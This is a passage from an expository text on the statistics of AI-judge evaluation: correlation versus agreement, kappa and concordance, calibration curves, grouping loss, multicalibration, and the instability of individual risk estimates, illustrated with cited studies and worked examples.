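The correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another. For the two peak flow meters, it was 0.94 overall, 0.88 among people who blew less than 500 l/min and 0.90 among those who blew more. Bland and Altman call it absurd to conclude that the meters agree less well in each half of the range than overall. Only four people blew more than 500 l/min, and the meters agreed slightly better for them, with a spread of 30 l/min in the differences between readings, compared with 39 for everyone.

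A significance test doesn't show that the two meters agree. The correlation between their readings had a p-value below 0.001, which is good evidence that the readings are related, but we would expect that of any two instruments that measure the same thing.

Finally, real measurements that agree poorly can have high correlations. Two methods of estimating babies' gestational age had a correlation of 0.85, yet babies whom one method put at 35 weeks were anywhere from 34 to 39.5 weeks by the other. Another team found a correlation of 0.992 between the two types of peak flow meter, then raised it to 0.996 by joining the meters so that each breath passed through both. The team called this a "material improvement", which suggests that a correlation of 0.94 is not very high.

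### Same errors, different correlations

The dependence on range is easy to calculate. Suppose two graders mark the same essays, and each makes independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. Let σ be the standard deviation of the essays' true quality. True quality is the only thing the two sets of marks have in common, so the correlation between them is

r = σ² / (σ² + 1)

The difference between the two marks depends only on the two errors, because the essay's true quality cancels. Its standard deviation is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41, however much the essays vary in quality.

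| Standard deviation of true quality | Correlation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 9/10 = 0.90 | ±2.8 points |
| 1 point | 1/2 = 0.50 | ±2.8 points |

The graders are equally accurate in both rows, but the essays in the second row are more alike. By the same formula, the share of the variance that comes from error is 1 − r, so even a correlation of 0.992 could improve materially. When it rose to 0.996, that share halved from 0.8% to 0.4%.

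Bland and Altman (2003), in *Applying the Right Statistics*, use 100 simulated cases to show why a high correlation is weak evidence of agreement. The correlation between two measurements was 0.86 overall, but only 0.60 in the lower part of the range and 0.62 in the upper part. Adding 2 to every value of one measurement left the correlation at 0.86, though it would move the limits of agreement from −2.9 and 2.8 to −4.9 and 0.8.

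Researchers can therefore raise a correlation by choosing more varied cases. Bland and Altman mention a study that compared ultrasound estimates of fetal weight with actual birthweight. The birthweights had a standard deviation of 1,050 grams, compared with 560 grams in an unselected British sample. If the ultrasound's errors had a standard deviation of 300 grams, the correlation would be 0.96 in the study but 0.88 among ordinary births. Including many extreme cases is often good design because it reveals errors over the whole range, but it makes the correlation a poor guide to agreement on ordinary cases. A test set that mixes excellent answers with very poor ones raises an AI judge's correlation in the same way.

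Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, found a similar problem with KR-20, a reliability coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on every checklist item was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged these answers and got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong, but KR-20 was 0.52 both for its verdicts and for the correct ones. In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers became more varied in quality.

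The ordinary correlation between the judge's totals and the correct totals was 0.92, even though the judge credited each answer with almost half an item too many on average. It accepted 10.4% of the items that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present.

The 13 correlations that Li and colleagues collected are hard to compare for the same reason. Each study used its own cases, so a judge with a correlation of 0.9 in one study may be no more accurate than a judge with 0.6 in another.

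### How averaging raises the correlation

Many evaluations average a judge's scores for each system, such as a chatbot, and then correlate those averages with human averages. This usually gives a much higher correlation than comparing the scores case by case.

Suppose the average quality of different systems varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the answers within each system vary by 1.5, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 2. Assume that the reference scores are exactly right. The variance of true quality across all the answers is 0.5² + 1.5², or 2.5, and the judge's errors add 2², or 4. The correlation across single cases is therefore

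√(2.5 / 6.5) = 0.62

Averaging over 100 answers per system divides the variance within systems and the error variance by 100. The true averages then have a variance of 0.25 + 0.0225, or 0.2725, and the judge's errors add only 0.04. The correlation across systems is

√(0.2725 / 0.3125) = 0.93

The judge marks individual answers no more accurately than before. Its error on one answer can still be as large as 3.9 points in either direction, but its error on a system's average will usually be within 0.4 points.

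This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. If the judge favours some systems over others, averaging over more answers does not remove that bias. Suppose the judge adds a different fixed amount to each system's scores, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across systems.

| Judge's errors | Correlation across cases | Correlation across systems |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.62 | 0.93 |
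| Independent, plus favouritism | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Neither correlation can substitute for the other. The correlation across cases barely changes, so it is almost no help in detecting an error that badly distorts the comparison of systems.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports how well recent AI judges' scores correlate with human scores, both for single responses and for averages by model. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated responses from 25 language models on traits such as verbosity and guardedness (how cautious a model is and how readily it refuses). Human raters scored 300 of the responses. Across single responses, the correlation between the judges and the people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. For guardedness it was 0.60, and averaging the scores for the same responses by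 model raised it to 0.78.

When Contreras averaged the judges' scores over all 2,500 responses instead, the correlation for guardedness fell to 0.63. One likely reason is that the judges and the people were no longer rating the same sample, so an unusually cautious set of responses no longer raised both averages. With only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.18 to 0.84.

The gap can be wide in translation too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of multilingual judges, cites a study in which automatic evaluators were 83% to 88% accurate on whole systems but only about 51% to 55% accurate on single segments of text.

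### What kappa, intraclass correlation and concordance repair

Several other coefficients fix some of these problems. One is kappa, the chance-corrected measure of agreement on categories. If two raters agree on a share p of the cases and would agree on a share c by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose only 10 of 100 answers are acceptable. A judge that rejects every answer is right 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0 because chance alone would produce the same agreement.

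Kappa still depends on the mix of cases, much as correlation depends on the range. The earlier judge passes 85% of acceptable answers and 10% of unacceptable ones. When 40% of the answers are acceptable, it is right 88% of the time and its kappa is 0.75. When 5% are acceptable, it is right 90% of the time, but its kappa is only 0.41.

For graded scores, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual version squares the differences. It compares their average with the average that would result from pairing the two sets of scores at random:

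weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference / mean squared difference under random pairing)

The eight essays give 1 − 3.75/9, or 0.58. The concordance correlation coefficient gives the same value by another route. If r is the correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores, and b is the bias, then

concordance = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + b²)

Concordance improves on ordinary correlation mainly by including the bias in its denominator. Adding two points to all the judge's marks lowers the concordance from 0.58 to 0.40, while r stays at 0.59. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between cases. It also falls when one grader is harsher, if researchers use the version for absolute agreement.

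This sensitivity to bias appears in real judgments. *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese dataset for testing search engines, compares relevance labels from people and language models. Weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between people and 0.63 to 0.91 between models, but only 0.21 to 0.60 between a model and a person. The models were too generous on average, and those with less bias had higher kappas.

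These coefficients combine bias and scatter in a single number. For example, if the true quality of a set of essays has a standard deviation of 3 points, a judge that always marks exactly 2 points too high has a concordance of 18/22, or 0.82. An unbiased judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 points has the same concordance. Subtracting 2 points from every mark would correct the first judge completely, but shifting the second judge's marks would not reduce their scatter.

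These coefficients also depend on the range of quality. For the two graders with equal errors, the concordance and the intraclass correlation are both 0.90 when quality varies by 3 points and 0.50 when it varies by 1, the same values as r. None of them is measured in marks, so a student can't tell from a concordance of 0.82 how wrong a mark might be.

The intraclass correlation can also mislead, because one version describes a single rater's scores and another describes the average of several raters' scores. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, three people marked each of 15 AI-written solutions. The coefficient was 0.69 for one person's marks and 0.87 for the average of all three. Quoting the higher figure would overstate how reliable a single mark is.

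It is less clear how often kappa changes the assessment of a judge. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) argue for kappa using a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 points lower than people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores is 0.95, but its kappa is only 0.45. They then tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers, each also scored by three people. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Measured by kappa, 27 of those 36 also agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other, or more closely.

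However, the nine judges that failed the kappa test also had the lowest correlations of the 36. A cutoff of 0.825 on correlation alone would have picked the same 27 judges. All the judges had scored the same answers, so differences in range couldn't distort the comparison, and apparently none of the better-correlated judges was biased enough to fail the kappa test.

### Five coefficients that are one number

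*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveys how 24 papers on AI judges report agreement. Papers with graded scores tend to report several correlations, while those with yes/no verdicts or choices between two answers tend to report accuracy, win rates or kappa. The 24 papers rarely explain how they treated ties, invalid outputs or cases where the judge declined to answer.

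Rao and Callison-Burch also show that five popular coefficients are identical on yes/no data. These are Pearson's correlation (the ordinary r), Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. The result is classical, and the proof is short. Code each pass as 1 and each fail as 0, and count four kinds of case:

- TP: judge and human both pass the answer
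- TN: both fail it
- FP: only the judge passes it
- FN: only the human passes it

Pearson's correlation then simplifies to

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This is the definition of both phi and the Matthews coefficient. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks. With only two possible values, all the fails share one rank and all the passes share another, so ranking just relabels the 0s and 1s, which doesn't affect the correlation. The numerator of Kendall's coefficient is the number of pairs of cases that the judge and the human put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. The orders match when one case is a TP and the other a TN, which gives TP × TN pairs. They are opposite when one is an FP and the other an FN, which gives FP × FN pairs. Kendall's correction for ties gives the same denominator.

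A paper that reported all five coefficients for yes/no verdicts would be presenting one piece of evidence five times. According to the survey's table, none of the 24 papers clearly does this, so the proof is more a warning than a criticism of current practice. The coefficients do differ when the scores are graded.

Kappa has the same numerator as phi, up to a factor of two, but a different denominator. It equals phi when the judge and the human pass the same share of answers, and is closer to zero otherwise. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest using the gap between kappa and phi to detect a judge that is too lenient or too strict, but the gap can be tiny. In their example, the human passes 50 of 100 answers and the judge passes 60, yet phi is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400. Comparing the two pass rates directly is much more informative.

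Swapping FP and FN leaves all of these coefficients unchanged. The judge in that example wrongly passes 20 answers and wrongly fails 10. A judge that wrongly passed 10 and wrongly failed 20 would have the same accuracy, phi and kappa. If the two judges were screening for dangerous content, the first would let through twice as many dangerous answers as the second.

Measured agreement also depends on how one counts unclear verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch work through 100 cases in which the judge or the human sometimes answers "cannot assess". Kappa is 0.42 if they drop the cases with that answer, 0.39 if they count the answer as a fail, and 0.37 if they treat it as a third category.

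### A 40-point gap between agreement and kappa

The treatment of unclear cases matters for the largest recent comparison. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks in which the judge chooses between two answers. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred and allows ties, JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer in each pair, and RewardBench pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one.

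On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement (counting a kappa of 0.50 as 50 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, although its raw agreement was 85%. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues blame for the gap between raw agreement and kappa, can't explain all of it. They describe MT-Bench's three labels as balanced, which would make chance agreement about a third. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, far above the 0.51 they found. The rest of the gap probably arises because their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, whereas kappa apparently includes them. The results still support their advice not to rely on raw agreement, but don't show that chance inflates it by 40 points.

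The comparison between benchmarks is stronger evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raw agreement of 83% on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, but its kappa was 0.44 on MT-Bench and 0.65 on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places in rank between the two benchmarks.

Norman and colleagues also tested whether judges repeated their own verdicts and whether the order of the answers affected those verdicts. Qwen 3 8B reproduced its verdicts almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.99, yet across both orders it favored one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Its high reliability came partly from repeating this bias. Answer length had very little effect by comparison, since the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all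 21 judges.

Judges and people can also share a bias. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only the surface form of the answers to predict the labels in five public datasets. They correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A judge could therefore agree with people fairly often by responding to the same surface features, and no agreement coefficient would distinguish it from a judge that had assessed the content.

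### When only the order matters

Correlation is the right statistic when people need only a ranking. Bland and Altman accept that it helps to show whether two methods measure the same quantity, though it can't show whether they are interchangeable. If a judge marks every system five points too low, the ranking doesn't change, so a coefficient that penalises the bias would mark the judge down for an error that has no practical effect.

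Search engine developers, for example, collect relevance labels mainly to rank competing systems. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that language models label many more documents as relevant than people do, but do so to a similar degree for all the systems. The ranking of the systems is therefore fairly robust despite large disagreements about single documents. In *BenGER*, replacing the judge with a stricter or more lenient one changed the scores but preserved the order of the systems. However, the judge's marks for 15 solutions were off by 13 points out of 100 on average, and their correlation with the human average was 0.64.

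Even for ranking, a correlation that sounds high leaves many mistakes. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a judge puts two randomly chosen items in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

A judge with a correlation of 0.62 would put 71% of pairs in the right order, and one with a correlation of 0.93 would get 88% right. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.93 across systems would therefore put about one pair in eight in the wrong order, mostly pairs that are close in quality.

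The correlation must also be measured among the items that someone will rank. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used GPT-5 to pick the best of four answers to each of 5,000 questions. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Most of the variation was between questions (74% for GPT-5's scores and 81% for the reference scores). Knowing which questions tend to get better answers doesn't help to choose among answers to the same question.

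The judge's choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have. This was partly because GPT-5 gave two answers the same score about two thirds of the time. In a separate test with two answers at a time, asking it to compare them directly instead of scoring each one raised the share of the possible improvement from 21% to 61%.

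## Does a good calibration curve make a single probability trustworthy?

Instead of a mark, some judges give a probability, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct. One answer can't confirm or refute that figure, because the answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore check probabilities in groups, usually with a calibration curve.

### How to draw the curve

The simplest method sorts the cases into bins by predicted probability. Each bin becomes one point, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the share of cases where the event happened on the vertical axis. If the predictions match the frequencies, the points lie on the diagonal. The table shows invented data for a judge that estimated the probability that each of 1,000 answers was correct.

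| Predicted probability | Answers | Average prediction | Share correct | Prediction minus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 200 | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| 70% to 90% | 300 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 90% to 100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | +6 points |

The expected calibration error reduces the curve to one number. It is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs and weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

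0.2 × 15 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 6 points

The average prediction over all 1,000 answers is 84%, and 84% of the answers are correct, so the judge looks perfect on average. The expected calibration error detects errors that cancel between bins but not within a bin. If all the answers were in a single bin, it would be zero. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) notes that binning makes the calibration error look smaller than it is. Smoothed curves avoid fixed bins by averaging the outcomes of cases with nearby predictions.

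Current language models often do badly on this kind of check. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that the models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models to state their confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

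Developers can repair a curve by recalibration, which replaces each prediction with the frequency observed for similar predictions. For the invented judge, this would mean replacing 96% with 90%. Errors in individual predictions can remain even when the curve is perfect, and these are harder to fix.

### Four levels of calibration

*A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four levels of calibration for models that estimate medical risks, each stricter than the one above it in the table.

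| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted probability equals the overall rate of the event |
| Weak | In addition, the predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious overall |
| Moderate | Among cases given the same probability, the event happens at that rate |
| Strong | The predicted probability is right for every combination of the inputs that the model uses |

A model can achieve mean calibration without distinguishing between patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if 30% of patients have a disease, a model can do this by giving every patient a risk of 30%. This model also meets the definition of moderate calibration, because 30% of the patients given a 30% risk have the disease. Its calibration curve is a single point on the diagonal.

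To test for weak calibration, researchers fit a straight line on the scale of log odds:

log odds of the event = a + b × log odds of the prediction

Weak calibration means that the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. If a were 0 and b were 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) would have an actual risk of 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and those with a predicted risk of 10% would have an actual risk of 25%. Slopes below 1 are common when a model has fitted noise in a small dataset. Because the test uses only two numbers, a weakly calibrated model can still be wrong over part of the range of predicted risks.

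A perfect calibration curve establishes moderate but not strong calibration. Van Calster and colleagues show this by simulating patients with four risk factors, each with three possible values, giving 81 kinds of patient. One model overstated the effects of two factors and understated the effects of the other two. Its calibration curve for ten million patients followed the diagonal perfectly, but the true rates for particular kinds of patient were above or below the predicted risks.

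Checking directly whether predicted probabilities match observed rates for every kind of patient takes a huge amount of data. When 100 patients were divided among 81 kinds, many kinds had only one patient, so their observed rate could only be 0 or 1. Even for a model with the correct form, built on 10,000 patients and tested on 10,000 more, some observed rates differed from the predicted probabilities. The check is harder for an AI judge, because nearly every text it evaluates is unique.

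### Two groups behind one 70%

Suppose a judge gives each of 1,000 answers a 70% chance of being correct. Half are short factual answers, of which 90% are correct, and half are long calculations, of which 50% are correct. In total, 700 answers are correct, so the calibration curve is perfect. But the judge's probability is 20 points too low for the factual answers and 20 points too high for the calculations.

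The Brier score can measure this hidden error. It is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The squared difference is 0.3², or 0.09, for each correct answer and 0.7², or 0.49, for each incorrect one, so the judge's score is

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

A judge that gave the factual answers 90% and the calculations 50% would score 0.09 on the factual answers and 0.25 on the calculations, or 0.17 on average. So 0.04 of the original 0.21 comes from giving both groups the same probability, which statisticians call the grouping loss.

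The general formula takes one step. If a case has a true probability q and the judge predicts s, the expected squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). Let c be the average of q over all the cases that receive the prediction s. Averaging over those cases gives

Brier score = (s − c)² + variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which remains even when every probability is right. In the example they are 0, 0.04 and 0.17. The split resembles the earlier split into squared bias and variance, applied here to cases with the same prediction. A calibration curve plots c against s, so it can show only the calibration loss.

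In a medical example from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, a calibrated model might give a 60% risk of cancer both to patients from a group in which everyone has cancer and to patients from a group in which only 20% do. High accuracy doesn't rule out such differences either, because accuracy depends only on which side of the cutoff each prediction falls on.

Ordinary recalibration can't reduce the grouping loss, because it gives all cases with the same original probability the same new one. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) makes this point about language models. Even the best correction that preserves the order of the scores can leave differences between cases hidden while producing a perfect calibration curve.

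Researchers can't observe q directly, but they can split cases with the same prediction into subgroups and compare how often the event happens in each. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss, because cases within a subgroup may still differ in q. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers this way in 2022. Most had a substantial grouping loss on unusual images, such as paintings and toys, even after recalibration, but little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that classified questions by topic also had hidden errors on topics absent from its training, but showed no sign of them on familiar topics. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) later applied the measure to the confidence of language models. The models tested are old now, but the results suggest looking for hidden errors first when a judge evaluates unfamiliar work.

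### A search for hidden errors in twelve language models

Comparing subgroups requires knowing which ones to compare. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that searches for them. It first calculates each case's residual, the outcome (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. One residual is mostly noise, since an answer given 70% has a residual of either +0.3 or −0.7. The method therefore averages the residuals of similar cases.

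To decide which cases are similar, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a small neural network on the language model's internal state after it has read the question. The network learns to place cases close together when the language model errs in the same direction on them. A penalty stops the network from isolating each case, because doing so would only reproduce the noise. A case belongs to the overconfident region if the average residual around it is below −0.05, and to the underconfident region if that average is above 0.05. The researchers then measure the calibration error of both regions on separate test data.

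The first test of the method used simulated data with three clusters, where the true probability behind a 50% prediction was about 27%, 50% or 73%, depending on the cluster. The overall calibration curve looked nearly perfect, but the method's error estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

They then tested twelve base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, from the Qwen, Ministral, Llama and Gemma families. Three of the four datasets contain multiple-choice questions. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model acts as a judge, reading two responses and estimating the probability that a person preferred the first. The table summarises the worst-slice gap, which is the calibration error in the worse of the two regions minus the error over all test cases.

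| Dataset | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Models with a gap below 0.01 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (judging) | 7 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.132 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 6 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.124 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0.110 |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 3 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0.084 |

In the 18 combinations of model and dataset with a gap of at least 0.06, the worse region contained 41% of the test cases on average. Hidden errors were therefore common but far from universal. As a judge, Qwen3-8B had the largest gap, in a region that covered about 36% of the comparisons, while Llama-3.1-8B had almost no gap on the same data. HH-RLHF separates comparisons about helpfulness from those about harmlessness, but that division alone did not capture the regions the search found for Qwen3-8B.

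Some of the gaps are weak evidence. The largest gap on MMLU-Pro comes from about eight questions, or 0.7% of the test cases. A search for the worst region can also find a gap by chance, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar repeated the search for six combinations after shuffling the training labels. The gap vanished in three of them, but for Qwen3-8B as a judge, 0.063 of the original 0.135 remained. The remaining gap may include errors that an ordinary calibration curve would show. For example, if a model is overconfident mainly at high probabilities, a region with mostly high probabilities will have a larger error than the whole dataset.

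Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also used the estimated errors to correct individual probabilities. Across the twelve models, this reduced the calibration error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without making the well-calibrated cases worse. Two standard recalibration methods improved the overall curve, but their effect on the two regions was less consistent, and they often made the well-calibrated cases worse. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so we can't tell from this study how common hidden errors are in the judges people use today. In several model families, though, the calibration errors varied more between cases in larger models.

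### Calibrating many groups at once

Multicalibration requires the probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. A judge might have to be calibrated on medical questions, on long answers and on answers that cite a source. This is stricter than moderate calibration but easier to achieve than strong calibration, which would need a separate group for every combination of inputs.

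A simple algorithm checks every combination of group and predicted probability. It finds the one where a correction would lower the Brier score most, replaces the prediction there with the observed rate, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. Each correction lowers the score by the share of cases it affects times the squared gap between the prediction and the observed rate. In the two-group example, correcting the factual answers lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.2², or 0.02. Correcting the calculations lowers it by another 0.02, which removes the rest of the grouping loss.

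The result of a calibration check depends on which groups people think to check. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, estimated the probability that Qwen3-8B's answers to factual and exam questions were correct. After they calibrated the estimates by topic, the estimates between 70% and 80% for answers about computer security looked well calibrated. The average estimate was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct.

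They then looked at the reasoning the model wrote before answering. When it considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% of its final answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average estimates for the two groups were almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%. These figures are close to those in the invented example, but the percentages imply groups of only 34 and 53 answers.

Fedorova and colleagues had a language model label features of the reasoning, including expressions of uncertainty, revisions of earlier claims and checks of individual steps. They used these labels as extra groups. The table gives the Brier scores on held-out answers; lower scores are better.

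| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group with all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%. The calibration error within topics stayed about the same, so a team that checked only topics would have missed the improvement. The features only need to be statistically related to the errors, so the method doesn't assume that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

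Multicalibration needs labelled cases that resemble those the judge will evaluate. Adding more groups doesn't always help. Fedorova and colleagues construct an example in which an extra group makes the final predictions worse, because the algorithm always takes the largest immediate improvement. Finer groups also contain fewer cases, which makes their observed rates less reliable.

### The same patient, hundreds of models

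A probability can also be unreliable because slightly different data would have produced a very different one. Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, studied 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They built one model on all the patients and another on a random 500, with the same eight predictors in each.

The small model had a slightly better c-statistic, 0.82 compared with 0.80 for the large one. The c-statistic is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. Riley and colleagues then drew hundreds of new samples from each dataset, each the same size as the original but with some patients appearing more than once and others not at all, and rebuilt the model on each sample.

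| Patients used to build the model | c-statistic | Range across rebuilt models for a person first given a risk of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.82 | about 0 to 0.8 |
| 40,830 | 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The c-statistic barely reflected this instability. For the small dataset, 95% of the rebuilt models had a c-statistic between 0.77 and 0.82. Their calibration curves varied a lot, but a team that builds one model sees only one curve.

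In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) ran a simulation with known true risks and built 1,000 models, each on a different sample of 100 people. Estimates for one person with a true risk of about 0.5 ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 385 people per sample, the calibration curves were fairly stable, but the estimates for individuals still varied widely.

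More data solves only part of the problem. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. With a fixed method and 400 patients to train each model on, 95% of the estimates for an average patient fell within a range of 0.22. With 10,000 synthetic patients, that range narrowed to 0.04.

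They also varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour, the treatment of missing data and the hospital that supplied the training data. Even with 10,000 patients, the average range was 0.39. For the average patient, 11% of the models recommended a different decision from the majority, although the models separated malignant from benign tumours very well overall. Part of the 0.39 range comes from applying models trained on patients from Rome or Malmö to patients in Leuven, so a hospital with enough data of its own might see less variation.

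Few teams train their own judge from scratch, but recalibration and multicalibration also fit numbers to labelled cases, so they too are imprecise when those cases are few. If 14 of the 20 answers in a bin are correct, the observed rate of 70% has a standard error of about 10 points, so another 20 answers could easily have given 60% or 80%.

### The case for settling for moderate calibration

Van Calster and colleagues agree that strong calibration would be best for individual patients, but they consider it unattainable. The model would need exactly the right mathematical form, including every interaction between its inputs, and perfectly estimated effects. Errors in measuring the inputs make this harder. Pursuing strong calibration can also backfire, because a more complicated model fits more of the random noise in its data.

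They also prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are no worse overall than treating everyone or treating no one. Let t be the risk at which treating and not treating a patient are equally good. Treating a healthy person then does t/(1 − t) times as much harm as treating a sick person does good. With a threshold of 0.2, for instance, four needless treatments cancel the benefit of one necessary treatment. The net benefit per patient is

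(true positives − false positives × t/(1 − t)) / number of patients

Now consider all the patients with a predicted risk of p. Moderate calibration means that a share p of them have the disease, so treating them has an average net benefit of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected net gain from treating a patient is positive when p is above the threshold and negative when it is below. Someone who follows the model treats only the patients above the threshold. Treating no one would give up the gains above the threshold, and treating everyone would add the losses below it, so neither policy can do better than the model.

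The proof is sound, but its guarantee applies to the population as a whole. Suppose a company accepts answers with at least a 60% chance of being correct, which implies that a wrong acceptance loses 1.5 times as much as a correct one gains. The judge gives 70% to all 1,000 answers, so the company accepts all of them.

| Policy | Net benefit on 500 factual answers | Net benefit on 500 calculations | Total |
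|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow the judge (accept everything) | 450 − 1.5 × 50 = 375 | 250 − 1.5 × 250 = −125 | 250 |
| Use the right probability for each group | 375 | 0 | 375 |

The guarantee holds, since 250 is better than nothing and no worse than accepting everything. But a customer who asks only for calculations would be better off if the company rejected every calculation. The guarantee is also easy to meet. A model that gives every patient the overall event rate meets it, because following that model always means treating everyone or no one.

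How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to benefit the population or the individual patient. Barreñada and colleagues argue that benefit to the population is enough to justify using a model, even if an equally useful model would recommend the opposite for a particular patient. They want doctors to consider the uncertainty when discussing treatment. Riley and colleagues add that an unstable risk estimate may be harmless if it stays far from the treatment threshold. If doctors treat everyone above 10%, it makes little difference whether a patient's estimated risk is 30% or 90%. They still think it is worth trying to make individual estimates stable, since most consultations aim to help the individual patient.

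A third option is to report how uncertain each probability is. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) recommends this and gives the example of a calculator for brain injuries. The calculator estimates that a hypothetical patient has a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The risk is high anywhere in that interval. An interval from 0.081 to 0.891 would be of little use to a doctor because it includes both low and high risks.

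Accounting for uncertainty can change the decision. In another example from the paper, a man would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 0.05. The model's equation gives 0.051, but the average over its uncertainty distribution is 0.047. The paper does not recommend that doctors show every patient an interval, because a single probability is already hard to explain. Such intervals also usually cover only the variation between samples, which in the ovarian cancer study was much smaller than the variation from other choices, and they don't reveal hidden groups.

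### Does a single case have a true probability?

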